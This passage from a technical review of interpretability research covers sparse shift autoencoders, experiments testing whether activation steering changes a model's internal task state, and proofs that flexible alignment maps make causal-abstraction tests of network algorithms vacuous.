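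In the example, sparsity rules out the wrong vectors if some pairs change only b. Describing such a change takes one number with the correct vectors but two with (1,0) and (1,1), since (0,1) = −(1,0) + (1,1). If a and b always changed together, both choices would usually need two numbers, and sparsity could not separate them. If they changed by exactly equal amounts, the wrong vectors would need only one. Under the continuity assumption, such coincidences have probability zero, but real concepts may violate this assumption, because switching a word from English to French looks more like a fixed step than a change in a continuous quantity.

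The table shows mean correlation coefficients between learned coordinates and concept labels, computed from final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B. Gemma Scope is a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders. The linear probes had access to the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, up to two changes per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
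| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies with gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The first row cannot test the main theorem because, with one varying concept, every invertible linear map is a rescaling. The correlated concepts do test it, and the advantage is largest there. On refusal, the advantage is smaller than the variation between runs.

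English-to-French vectors learned from words for occupations transferred to words for household objects, while those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. But identifying concepts better does not always mean steering better. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts, the correlations used to measure identification fell substantially, yet the learned vectors matched the true differences between held-out pairs more closely.

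### Changing a state or pushing an answer

A vector that reliably shifts one behaviour may do so by changing a value that later layers use in their calculations, or by pushing the output towards a particular answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces a task that separates these possibilities.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the token for this bit so that it represented the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. If later layers use the edited value, the model should apply the next move to the edited state.

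It did so in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent for edits in random subspaces. When the experimenters kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. They also pasted in an activation from another sequence whose next bit conflicted with the correct one. The model followed the current move in 80 and 90 percent of cases. An edit that only pushed towards one answer would have failed these tests. Models fine-tuned only on final answers stayed at chance.

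Shih and colleagues then applied *function vectors*, a steering method that averages the outputs of a few influential attention heads. Under the first set of rules, a function vector produced the target state in 64 percent of new cases. Only 6 to 13 percent of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace used in the earlier edit, and they conclude that the vector does not directly write the hidden bit.

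That conclusion seems too strong. A random vector would have only 0.4 percent of its squared length in that subspace. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the earlier edit and had a typical cosine of 0.25 with it, so it contained roughly half of that edit. The rest of the function vector may have little effect on the answer, which is possible under the null-space argument. Steering again with the shared part removed would show whether that part causes the effect.

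Their main experiment tested the *correspondence hypothesis*, that a successful function vector recreates the activation the model naturally has at that layer when it performs the task. They used prompts with ten worked examples, such as English words and their Spanish translations, and made shuffled versions that paired the questions with the wrong answers. They then tried several interventions at the final token to restore the correct behaviour on the shuffled prompts. The table gives each intervention's gain in preference for the right answer, as a fraction of the gain from inserting the unshuffled prompt's activations at every remaining layer. Each column averages 64 prompts.

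| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function vector at its usual length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Correct prompt's activation, at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, lengthened to match the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
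| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The hypothesis predicts large effects in the second and third rows, but both are near zero. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The direction mattered in Llama, but in Qwen another task's vector worked at least as well as the correct task's vector.

The two failed predictions are less surprising than they look, because the experimenters added the vectors after layers 7 and 8 but built them from heads in layer 13 or later. The correct prompt's activation at layer 7 or 8 cannot contain those heads' output. The result at natural length is also weak evidence, because an effect proportional to length would be 0.007 in Qwen and 0.032 in Llama, and both values lie within the reported intervals. The experiment does rule out that steering restores the natural activation at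 the layer where it acts. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task state could be in other tokens or arise in later layers.

In one test, adding a vector and then subtracting it a few layers later removed its task-specific effect, so the early layers had not converted it into a lasting task state. In another, the prompt assigned the right answer to a different label and the steering effect did not change to match, so the vector is not a general signal for "the correct answer".

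Shih and colleagues ran a supplementary test relevant to the null-space argument. They removed the part of each vector that had a first-order effect on the answer, and the steering effect was almost unchanged, at 0.545 in Qwen and 0.796 in Llama. They call the test inconclusive because rounding error exceeded a tolerance they had set in advance. If the result holds, a first-order proof explains little about vectors this long.

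### Flexible maps can match almost any algorithm

Some researchers claim that the network implements a particular algorithm, which is a larger claim than that a direction controls a behaviour. They test it by *causal abstraction*. They apply an invertible *alignment map* to a layer's activations and assign some of the resulting coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. They then swap those coordinates between two inputs, undo the map and run the rest of the network. The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output when the corresponding variables are swapped.

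Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
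- The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's variables in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The first two assumptions mean that each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore look up the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input, store it in one coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the others. Swapping that coordinate between inputs usually produces a combination that no input gives. We can choose where the inverse map sends this combination, and the third assumption lets us choose an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The map itself then contains the algorithm's answers. Such a map is much less constrained than an elementwise distortion, which keeps each factor in its own coordinate.

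The experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, the network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. With orthogonal maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small network, which suggests that the algorithm's variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was near perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. A nonlinear map even reached over 80 percent accuracy on a network with random weights.

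In a second task, Pythia language models had to finish sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. Nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size tested, although these models cannot do the task. Training fits the map to the algorithm's answers, so the map can learn to solve the task itself. Orthogonal maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy over the course of that model's training roughly followed the model's own.

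The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on inputs with one set of names and tested it on inputs with another, its accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some empty matches.

The other remedy is to restrict the map. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define implementing an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies the class. In a network trained on the task with pairs of objects, grouping neurons directly did not reveal the algorithm, but rotating a layer did. They hold that the choice of class should depend on what we want the explanation to do, especially in predicting how the network generalizes, and they do not claim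 that linear maps are always the right class.

The architecture gives another reason to choose one class of matrices over another. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, a search over orthogonal matrices can find the same matches in every equivalent copy of the model. Among the values of an attention head, that search could succeed in one copy and fail in another. A search over all invertible matrices would avoid this problem, but it could also find more false matches.

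Restricting the map to linear functions does not eliminate false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a flexible linear map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too limited for some of the harder tasks, so researchers cannot always use the simplest class of maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable, unless the matching also assigns each variable a separate block of coordinates.

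Researchers can check for such false matches by varying what comes after the edit, as Shih and colleagues did with the next move. An edit that changes only grammatical number should turn "walks" into "walk" but should not change whether a later sentence calls a singular subject "he" or "she".
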